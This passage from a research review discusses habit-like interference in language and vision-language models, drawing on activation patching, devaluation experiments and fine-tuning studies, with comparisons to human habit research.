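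None of this explains why stronger habits caused more interference in Wang's other three kinds of redefinition, because habit strength did not predict interference for opposites. An experiment that redefined "doctor" as "forest", for example, could test whether the activations for the familiar word matter more when its association with "hospital" is stronger.

### Judging an item and choosing its label

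To classify an item, a model has to judge it and express the judgement with the right label. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) proposed that models do this in two consecutive steps, inference and verbalisation. They tested the idea on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

In their main task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The examples in one prompt are labelled "true" and "false", while those in the other use "cat" for true and "dog" for false. Suppose the model would answer "true" to the first prompt and "dog" to the second, which contains a different pair of sentences to judge. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the first run into the second. If that activation contained a judgement not yet turned into a word, the second run should output "cat", which neither run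 would have produced by itself.

| Layer patched in Gemma-7B | Most common answer | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | dog | The judgement is not yet available at the last token |
| 18–20 | cat | The judgement is available, but the label is still open |
| 21–27 | increasingly, true | The model has already chosen a label |

At layers 18 to 20, the patch produced the predicted answer at least 70 percent of the time with nearly every set of labels. The sequence was similar in the other models and in tasks on film reviews and news topics. In the news task, which has four labels, patched models sometimes printed a related word such as "science" where the usual label was "sci/tech". The judgement was apparently still present after the patch, but the model had not converted it into one of the labels in the prompt.

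The copied activation might have contained only the sentences, with the judgement computed in the second run. To check this, Tao and colleagues gave the first run a different task with the same sentences and kept the ordinary task in the second run. The answer to the different task could then come only from the copied activation. In all but one setting, the output matched that answer clearly more than half the time, so the model had already computed the judgement before the patch. These results varied more between tasks than the main results did.

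When a test swaps the usual labels, a wrong answer could come from misjudging the input or from choosing the wrong label for it. If a model calls a positive review "positive" when the examples require "negative", it may have used the habitual label, which would be a habitual intrusion. It may instead have misjudged the review as negative and then applied the swapped labels correctly, in which case the error is not a habitual intrusion.

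Patching could help show whether the model misjudged the input or judged it correctly and then gave the wrong label. A researcher could copy the middle-layer activation from the run with the wrong answer into a run with ordinary labels. If that run then printed "positive", the original judgement was probably right and the error arose later. Tao and colleagues were not trying to explain such errors and concentrated on settings where the model was at least 70 percent accurate. Labels such as "cat" and "foo" also don't conflict with any strong habit. Their results identify the step at which a habitual label could replace the required one, but don't show that this happens.

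In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) found a similar division when the prompt both stated the rule in words and gave examples. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B in six languages. The standard rule was to output "dog" if a number was greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, and the exchanged rule swapped the two words.

The table shows results for Gemma-3-4B when the patched run had the standard rule and a number above 5, so it would have answered "dog" without the patch.

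| Run supplying the activation | Its own answer | Answer after patching layer 22 | Answer after patching layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged rule, number above 5 | cat | dog | cat |
| Exchanged rule, number not above 5 | dog | cat | dog |

At layer 22, the copied activation indicated whether the number was above 5, and the receiving run used its own rule to turn this into an animal. At layer 23, the copied activation already determined the animal. The researchers found a layer that separated the condition from the answer in this way for 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, and the exception narrowly missed their cutoff.

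They then looked for a part of the model that applies the mapping regardless of the two labels. They trained an intervention to find a few directions in the activations that would switch "dog" and "cat". It worked almost perfectly for those labels but almost never for "fox" and "owl", so the directions were tied to particular words, although in Gemma-3-4B the intervention also worked about 98 percent of the time for "dog" and "cat" in other languages. They searched only small sets of directions and groups of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), so a general mechanism could exist in another form.

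This result is a reason for caution about interventions that appear to make a model follow a rule. An edit that appears to make a model use swapped sentiment labels may only make it favour the word "negative" over "positive". Testing the edit with a second pair of labels would help distinguish these possibilities. However, the experiment does not test habits, since numbers above 5 have no ordinary association with dogs.

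### Features linked to conflict in a vision-language model

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, which tested pictures containing two coloured words, also examined the inside of InternVL3.5-4B using transcoders. These are a variant of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as many separate features, only a few of which are usually active at once. The study compared the average features for different kinds of picture and grouped features that tended to be active on the same tokens into "supernodes" spanning several layers.

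The study identified supernodes, or groups of features, for the word RED in layers 3–15 and 19–33, and for the colour red in layers 8–11 and 19–33. The word and colour supernodes partly overlapped in both the early and late layers, so the model does not seem to process words and colours in entirely separate pathways. In the early layers, the word supernode contained more features, which the study compares to the greater automaticity of reading in people. But the colour supernode was larger in the late layers, and a supernode's size doesn't show how strongly it affects the answer.

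Another supernode, in layers 24–25, was more active on a conflicting second word when the first word was also conflicting than when the first word was congruent. Setting its features to zero greatly increased Stroop errors on the second word.

| First word | Errors before, percent | Errors after, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5 | 59.2 |
| Incongruent | 2.5 | 20.8 |

The change hardly affected answers when the second word was congruent. This suggests that the model needs these features to name the ink when a conflicting word is present. They don't seem to account for the benefit of an earlier conflict, though, because removing them increased the difference between the two rows from 15 to 38 percentage points.

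The features may also do something more general than resolve conflict. They were active in many unrelated contexts and had no clear interpretation, and removing them sometimes made the model repeat the word "ink" instead of naming a colour. Congruent words are a weak control for general damage, since the model can get them right by reading. Rows of coloured Xs would be a better control. The transcoders may also fit InternVL imperfectly, because they came from Qwen3-4B, the text model on which it was built, and further training had since changed the weights.

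### Words and ink colours in CLIP

CLIP's encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Teker and colleagues compared the embeddings of their 90 incongruent pictures with those of plain colour names such as "red" and "blue". The embedding was closer to the written word for 87 pictures and to the ink colour for three. Adding words to coloured images also changed the distances between embeddings more than adding colour to grey words did.

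They then tried to change the word or ink colour by editing the embedding directly. To turn red into blue, they subtracted a vector representing red and added one representing blue:

E′ = E − μ<sub>red</sub> + μ<sub>blue</sub>

Each vector was an average over pictures with the feature, using only the parts of the embedding that responded to it consistently. An edit succeeded if the new embedding matched the caption for blue better than the caption for red.

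| | Editing the word | Editing the ink colour |
|---|---|---|
| Successful edits | 100% | 36.7% |
| Average similarity to new caption minus old | +0.0934 | −0.0017 |
| Average length of the vectors | 6.36 | 2.99 |

The word vectors were longer and more distinct from one another than the ink vectors. The ink vectors mostly pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.79 (1 would mean the same direction), so swapping one for another changed less. The larger size of the word edits does not fully explain their greater success. Doubling the ink edits would make them nearly as long as the word edits, but Teker and colleagues report that ink edits stayed near chance even at that size.

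Two details of the method are unclear. According to the main text, the vectors came from all pictures with a given word or ink, but according to the appendix, they came only from congruent pictures. If the appendix is right, the vectors for the word RED and the colour red would be identical, because they would come from the same pictures. The researchers also scaled every embedding to length one, according to the appendix, but averages of such embeddings can't differ by more than 2. The ratio between the lengths is therefore more useful than the lengths themselves.

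These results fit CLIP's strong preference for written words, but they concern what is prominent in an image before any instruction applies. The researchers did not edit the embeddings of models that answer in text. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the same pictures depended heavily on the wording of the question, so a prominent word does not by itself determine the answer.

### Limits of the interventions

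Wang's patching experiments covered only models with up to 2 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues found much less excess Stroop interference in models with at least 27 billion, so the mechanism could also differ in those larger models. An experiment on rhyming shows that results from small models can fail to hold in larger ones. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), patching the last word of a line, for example from "bliss" to "joy", could change the rhyme in the next line. The effect was close to zero in Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. It appeared at 4 billion, with a peak of 0.48, and reached 0.74 at 32 billion.

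Tao and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the division between judgement and label isn't confined to small models. But among the experiments described here, only Wang's patched a language model to undo a trained habit. The largest model in Thavarasa and Sukumar's 2026 study has 12 billion parameters. Researchers also need access to a model's activations, which developers of leading commercial models generally don't provide.

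Artificial items may make patching look more effective than it would be elsewhere. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied conflicts between facts that a model had learned in training. Patching the best layer changed Qwen3-4B's answer in 58.6 percent of artificial conflicts but only 27.4 percent of real ones. The rate was also lower for real conflicts in the other three models. Wang's items are artificial too. They are short, use only single-token words and were chosen because they showed interference.

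A patch can also put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, under simple assumptions, replacing individual values with those from other runs will eventually produce such a state. The model may then give the expected answer through a process it never normally uses.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all ordinary test prompts but could respond to an intervention. They then trained interventions of the same general kind as Thavarasa and Sukumar's, this time to switch between "he" and "she". For three of the four pathway types, 81 to 100 percent of the successful interventions worked mainly through the hidden pathway.

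The problem was much rarer in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on individual neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one grammar task, but only when the intervention could not use the directions that normally carry the information. The risk may therefore be greatest when an experimenter optimises an intervention to produce a particular answer. Wang and Tao and colleagues avoided this by copying whole activations from real runs, but the combination of two runs can still be unnatural.

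Liu and Chen propose keeping the activity of later neurons within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the patched model then changes its answer, the patch probably relied on abnormal activity. The check worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their activity levels was unusual. The check would be worth trying on Wang's patches from other items, since recovery scores as low as −4.26 suggest that some of them put the models into very unusual states.

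## Training a habit and then changing what is correct

Patching can show which activations support an old answer, but not how much training made that answer habitual. In most tests of models, researchers have to guess at this history. *Inverse IFEval*, for example, attributes some errors to training data that tie a type of problem to one method of solving it. But nobody counted how often the two occurred together, or compared the model with one that had seen them together less often.

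A stricter test uses training to create the association before changing the correct answer. An experimenter trains one copy of a model briefly on a mapping and an identical copy for much longer, then changes the correct answer for both. If the copy trained for longer gives the old answer more often, the extra training must be the cause. The remapping experiment on people worked this way. Under time pressure, participants made habitual errors after four days of practice but not after a single session.

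### Making an outcome worthless

Researchers who study habits in animals often change what a response is worth instead of which response is correct, a procedure called *outcome devaluation*. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe the classic version in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then take it away from the lever and either feed it pellets until it is full or pair the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. When the rat returns, pressing the lever produces no pellets, so the rat can't learn during the test that they are no longer worth the effort.

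After moderate training, rats press a lever less once the food it delivers has been devalued. Their pressing is *goal-directed*, meaning that it depends on what they expect to get and how much they want it. After extensive training, they keep pressing, which suggests that the lever and its surroundings trigger the action regardless of the outcome.

A computer program can also pass or fail this test, and the reasons show what the test measures. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe agents that learn from reward in different ways. One kind stores a single value for each action, based on past rewards. If pressing has earned a value of 1, it keeps that value when the pellets become worthless elsewhere, and the agent goes on pressing. Another kind separately stores how often each outcome follows an action, M, and how much each outcome is worth, R:

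value of pressing = Σ<sub>o</sub> M(press, o) × R(o)

Setting R(pellet) to zero immediately lowers the value of pressing, so this agent stops without needing to simulate the steps from the lever to the food. Passing the test therefore shows that the action depends on the outcome's current value, but not that the agent planned it.

The first agent would fail even after brief training, as long as it had learned to press. A failure alone is therefore not evidence that long practice created a habit. Showing that requires comparing the results of short and long training.

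### Five attempts to train habits in people

De Wit and colleagues made this comparison in five experiments on people. In the first two, participants pressed foot pedals to avoid an electric shock or a loud noise, and the experimenters then removed the electrode or earpiece on one side. In the third, participants earned fictitious coins, some of which later lost their value. The last two closely followed a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, the only published one to find that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. Participants pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they wanted no more.

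| Outcome | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per stimulus | 33 trials | 1.8 |
| Avoiding a noise | 72 | 4 trials per stimulus | 48 or 96 trials | 0.7 |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per stimulus | 160 trials | 4.0 |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses | 4.0 |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses | 3.7 |

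A Bayes factor of 4 means that the results are four times as probable if the length of training makes no difference to the effect of devaluation than if it does. The first two values are close to 1 and give little evidence either way, while the other three are moderate evidence against an effect of training length. In the noise experiment, the group with 48 trials was less sensitive to devaluation than the group with four, but the group with 96 trials was not.

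In all five experiments, people kept responding to some extent for worthless outcomes, as they would from habit, but they didn't reliably do so more after more practice. De Wit and colleagues caution that longer training might still have produced an effect, and cite a diary study in which everyday habits took an average of 66 days to form. They also suggest that healthy people may form habits in such experiments and then easily override them.

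The remapping experiment supports this last suggestion, since people made habitual errors mainly when they had 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to prepare. The coin test showed each stimulus for one second, which may have given people enough time to override the habit.

Some later experiments have been more successful. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a mobile game made people less sensitive to devaluation. But more engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour, though the experimenters had to exclude roughly 30 to 50 percent of participants.

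How much people have practiced a response is a poor measure of how habitual it is. The frequency of a pairing in a model's training text calls for the same caution, because the model may still follow a new rule that conflicts with a common pairing.

### A proposed experiment with copies of a model

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation experiment for language-model agents. Nobody has run it yet. They want to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour, in which people repeat an action despite its unwanted consequences. One is that habits have become too strong. The other is that people have weak goal-directed control, perhaps because they don't know well enough which action leads to which outcome.

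The experiment would have four steps:

1. Train identical copies of an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues, one copy briefly and the other at length.
2. Make one outcome worthless. Either tell the agent so, or cut the reward for that outcome to zero in a separate phase and say nothing.
3. Test the agent without feedback, so that it can't learn from the test.
4. Check whether it knows which response earns which outcome, and silence the internal pathway that links the cue directly to the response.

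The two explanations predict different results.

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Responding for the worthless outcome | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Poor | Intact |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | The agent still responds | The agent stops responding |

Telling the agent about the change is the version closest to a stated rule. The silent version needs a more careful design than the one proposed. If the separate phase presented the old cues and let the agent respond for zero reward, the agent could learn that those responses are no longer rewarded. This would be further training on the response, whereas the rat's pellets are devalued away from the lever.

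The silencing step may be impossible in current models because it requires separate habit and goal-directed components, which Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge current architectures rarely have. They also note that simple devaluation tasks can be solved in many ways, so behaviour alone reveals little about how the agent produced it.

### Whether a model is repeating what it has read

Schulz and Scheuber raise another objection to experiments of this kind. A model's training text includes textbooks that describe how habits form and how people behave in psychology experiments. A model could therefore show the human pattern by predicting it from that text, even if nothing like a habit produced it. They call this the *extrapolation explanation*.

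When the supposed cause is text in the prompt, Schulz and Scheuber propose giving the same text to at least two models from other developers and asking them to predict how a person and a model would respond. They tried this on a study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Three forecasting models predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 might still have had something like anxiety, but the experiment couldn't distinguish this from a likely continuation of the text.

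Forecasts can't serve as the control for a change produced by training, because there is no prompt for the other models to read. The control is instead a *told copy*, which is the model as it was before training, with the training examples or a description of them in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the information in the prompt was enough to produce the change. If it doesn't, but can use such descriptions in another task, the training did something that the prompt did not. This evidence is still imperfect, because information in a prompt can affect a model differently from the same information in its weights.

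Olsson and Phelps found that being told about a threat can affect people differently from experiencing it or watching someone else experience it. One group received shocks after seeing a face, another watched someone else receive them, and a third was only told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups showed a fear response when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly for conscious recognition, only the first two groups still responded.

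Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text tested the extrapolation explanation with a forecast or a told copy.

The objection applies only partly to Stroop results. If a model is told to name the ink colour and answers "red" when the word "red" is printed in blue, it has failed to follow the rule, whatever the reason. The objection matters more if someone takes the error as evidence that the model has the same conflict between reading and colour naming as a person, because descriptions of the Stroop task are common and include the prediction that colour naming will suffer more than reading.

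But copying the human pattern doesn't explain the size of some of the effects. Hou and colleagues' models answered with the word far more often than people did. Descriptions of human performance also don't predict how much Qwen2-VL's accuracy varied with the wording of the request. The objection is most serious for effects that match a textbook description in both direction and size, and forecasts could show which effects those are. A told copy can't help with these results, because no one has a copy of the model that never learned to associate the word RED with red.

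### Agents that keep to a trained action

Published experiments already use part of this design. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models on recorded actions in three text environments, covering household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. They tested each model before training and at several points up to 800 training steps. Each step used eight examples, so training had used 160 examples after 20 steps and 6,400 after 800.

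For the test, they kept the situation the same and changed the task so that the recorded action became wrong. If the recorded action was to choose blue on a product page, the new task might ask for red. The training data contained none of the new tasks. The table shows how often, in percent, four of the models still chose the recorded action.

| Model | Environment | Before training | 20 steps | 800 steps |
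|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | Household | 6.0 | 14.0 | 55.0 |
| Ministral-8B | Shopping | 4.9 | 1.9 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Household | 2.6 | 11.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shopping | 0.1 | 3.4 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Household | 1.0 | 2.1 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Shopping | 6.3 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Household | 1.4 | 6.6 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Shopping | 10.0 | 10.3 | 8.6 |

In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, the model chose the old action more often after 800 training steps than after 20. This comparison is more useful than the one with the untrained models, which may have written more answers in an unusable format. The researchers counted those answers as not choosing the old action.

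More training made the old action harder to override by instruction in these models. The result doesn't show whether they had learned a particular pairing or a general routine, such as putting an object down on arriving at a drawer. Giving a told copy some of the recorded actions in its prompt would show whether reading them is enough to produce the same errors.

Some of the errors occur even when the model has read the new task correctly. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that restated the task before each action, and it still chose old actions. In one case it correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

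Changing the training can reduce the problem. Liu and colleagues penalized the model when the recorded response became less sensitive to a change of task than it had been before training. Qwen3-8B then chose the old action less often, and its average success on new types of task rose from 42.5 to 47.6 percent. The benefit came from contrasting similar tasks. Replacing the task with a random one, which often had nothing to do with the situation, left success close to its level after ordinary training. Like symbol tuning, this method makes the context necessary for predicting the right answer.

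Robots can show the same failure. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. After the model was trained further on a fruit-picking task, the experimenters changed the fruit named in the instruction, for example from pear to peach, and left the scene as it was. The robot reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. The experimenters did not compare short and long training, so the results don't show how much training it took before the model ignored the new instruction.

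### Whether the old association survives further training

An experimenter can reverse a mapping by changing the instruction, which leaves the trained weights unchanged, or by training the model on new answers. Retraining may erase the old association or only stop it from affecting the output.

Longer training doesn't necessarily make the original learning more durable. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compared a model trained repeatedly on a set of solutions with one trained on them once. After later instruction tuning, the repeatedly trained model lost 9.6 percentage points more accuracy. The comparison measured problem-solving ability rather than a habitual answer, but it is another reason not to treat the number of repetitions as a measure of habit strength.

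In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed what happens inside a model when training removes a behaviour. They first trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol had several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. They then trained them further on text that used only half of the expansions.

The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions, whose share fell from about 50 percent to nearly zero. But when the researchers put one into the context, the models still represented it almost exactly like its synonyms and used it to predict what came next. This ability began to decline only after orders of magnitude more training. Lowering the learning rate η, which controls the size of each change to the weights, widened the gap. The time needed to stop producing the expansions was proportional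 to 1/η, and the time needed to lose the representations was proportional to 1/η². A rate ten times lower would delay the first change about tenfold and the second about a hundredfold. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in a model trained on two languages and then on only one.

A model that has stopped giving an old answer may therefore still retain much of what it learned about that answer. The evidence is indirect, because Luo and colleagues removed expansions without assigning a new answer to the same stimulus. The models also kept the ability to understand the removed expansions, which is different from a tendency to produce them. An experimenter could test a reversed mapping by training the model on the original answers again and counting the training steps. If the model relearned them in fewer steps than a copy that had only ever learned the new answers, some of the old association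 must have survived.
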